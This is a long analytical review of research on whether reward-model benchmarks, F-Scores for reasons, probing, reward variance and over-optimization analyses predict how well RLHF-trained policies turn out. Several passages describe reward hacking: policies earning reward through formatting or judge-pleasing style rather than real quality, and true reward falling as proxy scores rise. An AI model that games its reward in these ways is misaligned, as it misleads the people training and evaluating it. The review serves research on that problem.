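Many recent reward models write a comparison of two answers and then name the better one, instead of outputting a score. Benchmarks usually check only the verdict, so they can miss when a model picks the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that their presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a short bulleted list of advice, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because bullets are easy to scan. A policy trained on verdicts like this could earn its reward by using bullets without offering any sympathy.

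Lai and colleagues encountered the problem with two open models: Qwen3-14B, a general chat model that they used as a judge, and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model. The two models have almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences in which the annotators also explained their choices.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | RRM-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, F-Score | RRM-32B, F-Score |
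|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| PPE human pairs | 65.2% | 65.1% | 41.1% | 24.5% |

The researchers then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average test score kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model but collapsed with RRM-32B.

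The F-Score in the table is their attempt to explain the difference. It is the share of pairs in which the reward model gets both the verdict and the reason right:

$$\text{F-Score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - S)$$

S is the share of correct verdicts that come with a wrong reason. On HelpSteer3, S is 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, so its F-Score is 0.741 × (1 − 0.400) = 44.5%. For RRM-32B, S is 59.0%.

Gemini 3 Pro judges whether each reason is right by comparing it with a reference explanation. It identifies the decisive factors in the reference and rejects any rationale that misses them or is vague. For HelpSteer3, the reference combines what the human annotators wrote. RewardBench 2 and PPE have labels but no explanations, so Gemini generated a justification for each label. On 53 HelpSteer3 examples, Gemini's decisions matched those of human annotators with an F1 score of 0.90.

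### Seven reward models and one collapse

Lai and colleagues correlated accuracy and the F-Score with the policies' average score on eight tests. Accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.366 on HelpSteer3, 0.382 on RewardBench 2 and 0.220 on PPE. The F-Score had correlations of 0.947, 0.924 and 0.963, respectively.

These figures come from seven reward models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, two further-trained versions of each, and RRM-32B. The paper's table of policy results covers the first six. We can work out the seventh from the published correlations, five of which come out right if the RRM-32B policy averaged about 54.8. That is nearly three points below the next-lowest policy, though slightly above the untrained model's 53.9. Leaving RRM-32B out changes the comparison a lot:

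| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | F-Score, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human pairs | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The F-Score is still ahead on every benchmark, but six models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.81 from one of 0.90. Their 95% intervals are 0.00 to 0.98 and 0.31 to 0.99.

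Accuracy did not predict the collapse with RRM-32B. But this model is a poor test of the F-Score, because Lai and colleagues designed the F-Score to explain that collapse after seeing it. The other six models are a fairer test.

Those six include the better evidence that reasons matter. Lai and colleagues trained two versions of each Qwen model on the same preference data. They rewarded one version for every correct verdict and the other, called R-Align, only for correct verdicts whose reasons a second model also approved. The policies trained with the R-Align versions averaged 2.1 points higher at 8 billion parameters and 2.3 points higher at 14 billion.

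### The result on Arena-Hard alone

Of the eight tests, only Arena-Hard v2 is clearly arena-style, though WildBench, which uses real users' requests, comes close. The rest cover competition maths, science questions, programming, instruction following and long conversations. All six policies averaged slightly below the untrained model on the maths, science and programming tests but gained a lot on chat, so the overall average mixes losses with gains.

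| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2 F-Score | Policy's Arena-Hard v2 score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 62.4% | 46.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 89.2% | 66.1% | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 89.8% | 70.3% | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 70.2% | 51.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 88.1% | 62.5% | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 92.0% | 78.5% | 60.2 | 61.7 |
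| *Before PPO* | | | 26.5 | 53.9 |

On Arena-Hard v2, the F-Score no longer clearly outperforms accuracy. We calculated correlations of 0.74, 0.65 and 0.67 for the F-Score on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE, compared with 0.54, 0.90 and 0.56 for accuracy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 is the best of the six predictors, although picking the best after seeing the results overstates its predictive value.

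For the 14-billion-parameter models, training on verdicts alone lowered the reward model's F-Score on all three benchmarks, yet its policy scored 4.9 points higher on Arena-Hard v2. The training set-up may have limited the damage from bad reasons. It gave the lowest reward to any answer much longer than a reference answer (by 40% to 60%, depending on length), so the policies couldn't earn a higher reward by padding their answers.

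A more basic doubt about scoring reasons is that PPO uses only the verdict, and the reason a model writes down may not be what produced that verdict, so a model could judge well but explain its verdicts badly. DeepSeek-V3.2 gets more HelpSteer3 verdicts right in thinking mode than in chat mode (77.5% against 75.9%), but its F-Score is lower (54.0% against 57.0%). The F-Score may also favour models that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate of wrong reasons on all three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid reasons, but argue that this matters little in practice because other strong models also agree with the references most of the time.

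### More tests with Arena-Hard outcomes

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the human-written explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points and measures how many of them appear in a model's reasons. In one example, a user asks for adverts of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both pick the right answer. o3's reasons include that the other answer is too long and omits the game's name, while o3-mini's include the better answer's emoji and its heading, which describes the adverts as under 100 characters.

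Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, then used each to train a policy. On Arena-Hard v2, the policy trained with the second reward model scored higher on both creative writing (69.1% vs. 62.0%) and hard prompts (21.2% vs. 19.1%). Only the creative writing gap is well outside the reported error margins.

However, ordinary accuracy would have picked the same reward model. The one trained on reasons also scored higher on RM-Bench (87.1% against 84.9%) and on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements (82.0% against 75.7%). The experiment supports training on reasons, but it can't show that scoring reasons predicts policy results better than scoring verdicts does.

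The same is true of a newer experiment in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained four reward models from Gemma 3 12B and used each to train a Qwen3-4B policy. In the paper's own method, a helper model learns from human critiques which points a good critique should cover, and the reward model earns extra reward for covering them.

| How the reward model learned | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | Policy's AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Policy's Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
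|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 67.4% | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| Verdicts and consistency with human reasons | 66.6% | 40.2% | 18.9% |
| Verdicts and similarity to human critiques | 67.2% | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| EnGRICH | 70.3% | 42.8% | 21.4% |
| *Policy before training* | | 39.6% | 15.2% |

Ranking the four policies by their reward models' average accuracy gives the right order for AlpacaEval and swaps only two neighbours on Arena-Hard. However, three of the policies are within 0.4 points of one another on AlpacaEval, which weakens this evidence. The table mainly shows that one reward model was better than the others on everything. Consistency with human reasons did not help here, but Li and colleagues could apply that method only to the 12,000 training examples with human critiques, while the other three reward models were trained on all 60,000.

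### What a reward model can detect

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the internal representation of an ordinary reward model, which is the long list of numbers it computes from the prompt and answer before giving a score. Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model and train a simple classifier to predict human ratings of the answer from those numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the representation must contain information about the quality being rated. Their benchmark, MRMBench, does this for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harder version sorts answers into three levels for each quality, using about 1,000 test answers.

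To see whether this predicts training results, they trained ten reward models and ran PPO with each on the same Llama 3.1 8B policy. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's answers with the original policy's, one quality at a time. The prompts came from XSTest for harmlessness and from AlpacaEval 2 for the other qualities. For every quality, the classifier's accuracy had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the policies' win rates. A check with human annotators on 200 AlpacaEval prompts also found strong correlations for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

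They also calculated an overall win rate with the standard AlpacaEval software, which is the closest thing here to an arena result. MRMBench's average had a correlation of 0.89 with it, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. With ten reward models, the gap between 0.89 and 0.78 could easily be chance. (The published p-values for the other two benchmarks, 0.046 and 0.24, don't fit ten models. They should be about 0.008 and 0.34.)

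The ten reward models differ in only two planned ways. Huo and colleagues started from two base models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and trained each on 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 400,000 examples from one collection of preference data. More data should make a reward model both easier to read with a classifier and better at training a policy. If the amount of data had a correlation of 0.9 with each measure, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between them. Once we held the amount of data fixed, the observed 0.89 would shrink to

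$$\frac{0.89 - 0.81}{1 - 0.81} = 0.42$$

The two values of 0.9 are invented, but they show how much of the result could come from the amount of data alone. A developer doesn't need a benchmark to know that a reward model trained on 400,000 examples will probably beat one trained on 50,000 from the same source. Developers usually choose between reward models that different teams trained on different data, and this experiment includes no such models.

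The amount of data can't fully explain MRMBench's higher correlation, because RewardBench's correlation was only 0.34 for the same ten reward models. MRMBench seems to detect the improvement from extra data more reliably than RewardBench does, which is useful in itself. A fair test would compare MRMBench with the number of training examples as predictors of policy performance.

A probe also doesn't show whether a reward model uses the information it encodes to score answers well. A reward model that strongly favors long answers has to encode length, so the classifier may predict verbosity from it very accurately. A reward model that penalizes long answers could get the same MRMBench score, but PPO would push a policy toward longer answers with the first model and shorter answers with the second.

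### Personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the better answer as the one that suits a particular user. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that lists what each user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that meets those wishes and another that deliberately avoids them. One user, for example, wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. The chosen answer suggests how to have that conversation, and the rejected one covers only the technical side of the problem. Human annotators rated the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's wishes.

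The reward models normally receive neither the user's wishes nor the user's history, so they have to rely on the overlap between personal wishes and general good sense. The best model scores about 76% in its best subject area.

Ma and colleagues used six reward models to guide a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, through best-of-16 sampling and PPO. A larger Qwen model then graded each answer against the same list of preferences used to create the benchmark pairs. It graded answers one at a time, so the evaluation was not an arena-style comparison.

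| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| *Policy alone* | | 0.1363 | 0.1363 |

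According to the abstract, the benchmark's correlation with policy results is significantly higher than that of existing benchmarks. Spearman's rho is 0.257 for best-of-16 and 0.371 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. With six models, an unrelated benchmark would reach 0.371 or more about a quarter of the time, so none of these values is distinguishable from zero. Pearson's r, which we calculated from the table, is negative for both methods (−0.27 and −0.34).

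Ma and colleagues put more weight on measures of how well a benchmark identifies the top of the ranking, and their benchmark does well on those. It correctly ranks InternLM2-7B as the best of the six, which would happen by chance one time in six.

InternLM2-1.8B accounts for most of the disagreement. Its accuracy is barely above chance, but it came second with both methods. Without it, rho over the remaining five models rises to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. The PPO runs also look unstable. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the Skywork 8B policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on society and culture. Unstable training can't explain the best-of-16 result, though.

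*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests a related skill, a reward model's ability to adapt to a request for a particular style. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, another asks for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop, and each has a different right answer. The best of 24 models picked the right answer out of four only 49% of the time. Zhou and Li didn't train any policies, so the benchmark's predictive value is still unknown.

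### Better measurement or built-in agreement?

A benchmark often predicts an outcome better when both use the same criterion. For example, PPE's human pairs share a criterion with arena votes, as do RMB's labels with Arena-Hard's judge and MRMBench's verbosity score with a win rate for verbosity. Matching the benchmark's prompts to the policy's training prompts may help too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with policy improvement, and that accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training data predicted improvement much better.

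The favourable explanation is that a matched benchmark measures the preferences of the users a developer wants to please, while overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, including mistakes on material the policy will never be given. If this explanation is right, the developer should test reward models on those users' preferences, and the correlation is a good reason to use the benchmark.

But using the same judge for the benchmark and the arena can also raise the correlation without making the benchmark a better measure of quality. Suppose the reward model's quality accounts for half of the variation in benchmark scores and half of the variation in the policies' win rates, and fit to a judge's taste accounts for the rest of each. The correlation is 1 if both use the same judge and 0.5 if the two judges have unrelated tastes, even though the benchmark measures quality equally well in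 both cases.

Policies can exploit preferences that judges share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with a Qwen3 reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard v2's creative writing prompts with style control, above DeepSeek-R1 and just below o3. The policy probably learned what language model judges prefer, since such a small model from 2024 is unlikely to write better than DeepSeek-R1. Style control for length and markdown did not remove this advantage.

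Researchers could separate the two explanations by grading the same policies twice, once by the benchmark's own criterion and once by blind votes from people who have never seen that criterion. If the narrow measure still predicts the votes better than overall accuracy does, it is measuring something useful. If its lead disappears, the earlier agreement came from using the same criterion to score the reward models and grade the policies. For the F-Score, researchers would need to collect arena votes on policies trained with new reward models, including some not trained to give approved reasons. They would also need many more reward models than the six to ten in these studies.

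MRMBench's ten existing policies allow a test that requires no new training. Correlating each of the six scores with each of the six win rates gives 36 correlations, six of which pair a score and a win rate for the same quality. If the coherence score predicts the coherence win rate much better than the harmlessness win rate, then matching the quality matters. If all 36 correlations are about equally high, a general factor explains them, such as the amount of training data. The correlation of 0.89 with the overall win rate, which isn't tied to any one quality, suggests a general factor.

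## Experiments and theorems with a known true reward

People or language models judged the policies in most of the experiments so far, so the judges could be the cause of a weak correlation with benchmark accuracy. Researchers can rule this out by treating one reward model as the true reward. That model labels the data for other reward models, which act as imperfect copies of it, and then grades the policies trained with them. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this set-up. The true reward model is usually much larger than the copies, to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

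Even when the true reward is known, a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy, for at least two reasons. The reward model's mistakes may be among the answers that training steers the policy towards. Or it may rank answers correctly but score them so close together that the policy learns very slowly.

### Ten reward models, each the truth in turn

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it, which gives 90 pairs. The policy was the same Llama model, which they optimised with best-of-N sampling and with PPO, without a KL penalty.

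They wanted to predict policy regret, the loss from optimising a copy instead of the truth. Let J(π) be the average true reward of policy π's answers. Among all policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy, let J_max and J_min be the best and worst values of J. Then

$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. Nobody can find those two policies in practice, so Wen and colleagues used a substitute they call the normalised drop ratio:

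$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{copy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the starting policy π₀ has an average true reward of 2.0, optimising the true reward raises that average to 3.0, and optimising a copy raises it to 2.6. The ratio is 0.6, meaning the copy delivered 60% of the possible gain. Despite its name, a higher ratio is better. The paper's statement that accuracy is "positively related to policy regret" therefore means that more accurate copies tend to produce better policies.

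| Agreement between accuracy and the ratio | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A tau of 0.47 means that ranking by accuracy orders about 73% of pairs of PPO policies correctly. The last row is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position among the nine policies of the one from the most accurate copy. This average would be 1 if the most accurate copy always produced the best policy, and 0.31 if the copy were picked at random.

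These conditions favour a high correlation between accuracy and policy performance, because the same reward model defines the right answers and grades the policies, and the same prompts are used to measure accuracy and test the policies. A real arena adds noise, which would usually lower the correlation. The ten reward models also differ only in how many of their training labels were wrong. Reward models on a public leaderboard differ in many other ways, so the correlation among them could be higher or lower.

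### Which prompts and answers to test on

Wen and colleagues used RewardBench's prompts and answers, so they could check which categories predict chat results. Accuracy on Chat Hard predicted results on the Chat prompts better than accuracy on Chat itself did, with a rho of 0.68 compared with 0.53 for best-of-N, and 0.50 compared with 0.35 for PPO. However, the true reward model decided which answer was better, so this result supports Chat Hard's prompts and answers but is not evidence for its labels, which may conflict with arena votes.

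With best-of-N, accuracy on code and on maths best predicted results in the same subject. But with PPO, accuracy on maths correlated only weakly with maths results (rho 0.15), and the best predictor of chat results was accuracy on Safety (0.61). The Safety result is hard to explain if each category measures a separate skill. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO.

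As GPT-4o rephrased a larger share of the benchmark's prompts, the correlation with PPO results (rho) fell steadily, but the correlation with best-of-N results changed little.

Testing reward models on the policy's own answers did not reliably improve the correlation. With PPO, Llama's own answers gave a rho of 0.65, slightly above the 0.61 for RewardBench's original mix. With best-of-N, they gave 0.64, the lowest of the five answer sources tested.

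The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. Accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one was most predictive of best-of-N results, while accuracy on pairs of a top answer and a middling one was most predictive of PPO results. PPO changes the policy more than best-of-N does, so the reward model ends up comparing answers that are all fairly good. RewardBench's lopsided Chat pairs therefore test a distinction that matters little by the end of PPO.

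Going from two answers per prompt to five raised the rho slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, which is within the variation between samples. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two, and for a fixed number of comparisons the extra answers brought no significant benefit for PPO.

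*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found a larger difference. Its benchmark, RewardMATH, compares each correct solution with several wrong ones. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated weakly. The project also stresses keeping correct and wrong solutions similar, so the number of solutions compared may not be the main reason for the difference.

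### Over-optimization

In over-optimization, the true reward usually rises at first, then starts to fall while the reward model's scores keep rising.

Wen and colleagues start with the simplest kind of error, in which the reward model's score r is the true reward r* plus independent noise z. If both are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_r and σ, the average share of any increase in the score that is real is

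$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

They worked out numerically how this share depends on pairwise accuracy a, but there is also an exact formula:

$$d = \sin^2\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

(Here π is the number, not the policy.) Half of the apparent gain is real at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths is real at 90%.

Noise of this kind wastes effort but never makes a policy worse, because a higher score still means a higher true reward on average. The true reward declines only if errors get worse among high-scoring answers. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns with best-of-N sampling. The true reward hardly fell as N grew when it came from the reward model trained on clean labels, but it eventually fell for nearly every copy when it came from a reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Some copies had similar accuracy in the two cases, so accuracy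 could not have predicted which would lead to a decline.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses where reward model errors do the most damage. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, so the highest-scoring answers soon dominate.

We used their formulas to compare two reward models that each have a pairwise accuracy of 75%. One reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, and the other reverses the order of the better half. Both order every other pair correctly. The table shows the policy's win rate against the starting policy, according to the true reward, assuming rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

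| β | KL divergence | True reward | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

With strong optimisation, the first reward model works as well as the true reward, while the second loses almost all of its early gain. Both would get the same score on a benchmark that samples pairs evenly.

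Zhang and colleagues also tested a way to improve accuracy among the best answers. Their reward model used a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted criteria that a language model checks. GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by identifying what distinguished two strong answers. It also judged the trained policies, so that the rewards and the evaluation would share one standard. On LMArena prompts, the policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B was 29.7% when trained with the initial rubrics and 35.1% when trained with rubrics refined using four varied pairs of excellent answers.

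The theory also predicts that excellent answers are better material for refinement than good ones. With one pair per prompt, excellent answers gave 33.1% and good ones 32.8%, a gap far too small to detect with 1,000 test prompts. The gap was clearer for health questions (26.5% against 22.4%).

A benchmark could try to measure how prone each reward model is to over-optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) advises treating this measurement as a useful tool for designing benchmarks, not as the end goal.

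### Reward variance

A reward model can also be a poor teacher without making any mistakes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, studied how far apart a reward model scores the answers that a policy is likely to write. For a prompt x, they define the reward variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

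where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. Unlike accuracy, reward variance depends on the gaps between the scores and on how often the policy writes each answer.

Policy gradient methods such as PPO make answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. The size of the change depends on how far the score is from the average. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, the policy barely changes, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

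Razin and colleagues' main theorem puts a minimum on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The minimum is proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The theorem applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own scores, however accurate the reward model is. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem doesn't show that high variance makes training fast. The minimum time also depends on factors such as answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its weights.

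A second theorem covers a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every answer. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and another that gets almost every pair wrong but trains it quickly. The inaccurate model does this by scoring a single excellent answer far above all the others. Both theorems are about speed, so they don't rule out over-optimization later in training.

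### Same order, different gaps

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and three reward models score them. J's scores equal the true rewards.

| Answer | Policy's probability | J (the truth) | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 69% | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Bad | 1% | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| *Pairwise accuracy* | | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| *Reward variance* | | 0.226 | 0.039 | 0.839 |
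| *Initial rise in true reward* | | 0.086 | 0.0075 | 0.172 |

J and K put the answers in the same order and use the same range of scores. But K spends most of that range on the bad answer, which the policy hardly ever writes, and leaves a gap of only 0.1 between the two common answers. For the simplified policy, with no KL penalty, the true reward starts to rise at a rate of

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right)\left(r^*(y) - \bar{r}^*\right)$$

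For J, this is (0.3 × 0.71)² + (0.69 × 0.29)² + (0.01 × 1.29)² = 0.086. For K, it is 0.0075, so the policy initially improves about 11 times more slowly with K, even though K is perfectly accurate.

L wrongly scores the bad answer above the mediocre one, yet the policy initially improves twice as fast when trained on L as on the true reward. The policy almost never writes the bad answer, so this error has little effect at first. L also scores the good answer far above the mediocre one, which quickly moves the policy away from the mediocre answer.

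Best-of-N sampling reverses this result. It depends only on which answer scores highest, regardless of the gaps between scores, so J and K give the same answer from every batch. L gives a different answer when a batch contains mediocre and bad answers but no good one, which happens in 1.3% of batches of four. L, the fastest of the three for policy gradient training, is therefore the worst for best-of-N. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

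### Six reward models and a small policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true reward and Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking of answers to each prompt the same. They then trained the policy with each one using RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. The table shows four of the six reward models and the true reward.

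| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's own answers | Accuracy on dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Shrunken truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on a shrunken version of the true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models, and it sometimes fell.

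A typical benchmark tests reward models on answers from other language models, much like the test in the last column. Reward models that did well on such answers but badly on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimization.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with a smaller policy, changing one part of the set-up in three of them. The table shows the Pearson correlations with the rise in true reward after half a pass through the prompts.

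| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's own answers | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, different scaling of scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 1B, different fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The first experiment is the most favourable to reward variance. Each correlation appears to come from six reward models, so it has to exceed 0.81 to be significant, and the correlation for variance alone does so only once. The researchers also built the shrunken truth to have extremely low variance, so it may have a lot of leverage. Combining variance with accuracy is more promising, but it failed in the last experiment, where the reward models had more similar variances. A team choosing among ordinary reward models may well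 find that their variances are similar too.

### A different best reward model for each policy

Since reward variance depends on the policy's answers, the best reward model can change with the policy. Razin and colleagues tested this with four downloadable reward models and six starting policies, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The table shows the mean rise in true reward over three runs, with standard deviations from 0.003 to 0.017.

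| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
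| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes from policy to policy, and some of the differences are too large to be noise. But RewardBench scores are still quite a good guide here. The top scorer was the best choice for four of the six policies, including all three larger ones, and gave 84% and 87% of the best available gain for the other two. These four reward models have a wide range of RewardBench scores, which makes them easier to rank than the top scorers in PPE's experiment.

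The table also shows that variance alone is a poor basis for choosing a reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest accuracy on the policies' own answers. The scores it gave usually rose the most during training, but without a matching rise in the true reward.

### Can rescaling fix low variance?

A team could increase the variance of a reward model's scores a hundredfold just by multiplying the scores by ten. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before training and found in preliminary tests that further rescaling didn't change the results. They suggest that rescaling also magnifies the random error in estimating each update from a few sampled answers.

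Some training methods rescale scores automatically. GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. In the three-answer example, this narrows J's lead over K from about 11 times to about five. J still leads because most of K's variance comes from the rare bad answer.

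*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's rescaling makes updates especially noisy for prompts with low reward variance, as Razin and colleagues suspected. The minimum error in the update is inversely proportional to that variance. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) builds on the explanation that low reward variance slows training, and proposes a version of GRPO that increases the variance.

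*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) found that rescaling each prompt separately helped a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, mainly in the middle of training, when the variance differed most between prompts. With 7 billion parameters, the rescaling methods were statistically indistinguishable. Differences in variance between prompts may therefore matter less for larger policies, but Ge compared rescaling methods, not reward models.

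Razin and colleagues also repeated part of their test of downloadable reward models with GRPO. For Pythia 1B, the top scorer on RewardBench now gave the smallest gain of the four (0.067), and GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave the largest (0.131). The best choice of reward model still depended on the policy, even though GRPO rescales rewards.

### Mistakes that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by an overlapping group of researchers, proves that an accurate reward can also slow training by getting the policy stuck on mediocre answers. If the policy writes a mediocre answer much more often than an excellent one, training on the true reward first makes the mediocre answer even more common and the excellent one rarer, and the policy can take arbitrarily long to escape. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score avoids this, as L does in the example above.

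Other mistakes are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy rarely writes. The paper therefore proposes a "harm-aware" accuracy that doesn't count a mistake if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It would not count L's mistake, because the average score is −0.40 and the bad answer gets −0.9.

The researchers trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rho stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, rho has to reach about 0.56 to be significant. The pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the policies by win rate, which is closer to an arena-style evaluation.

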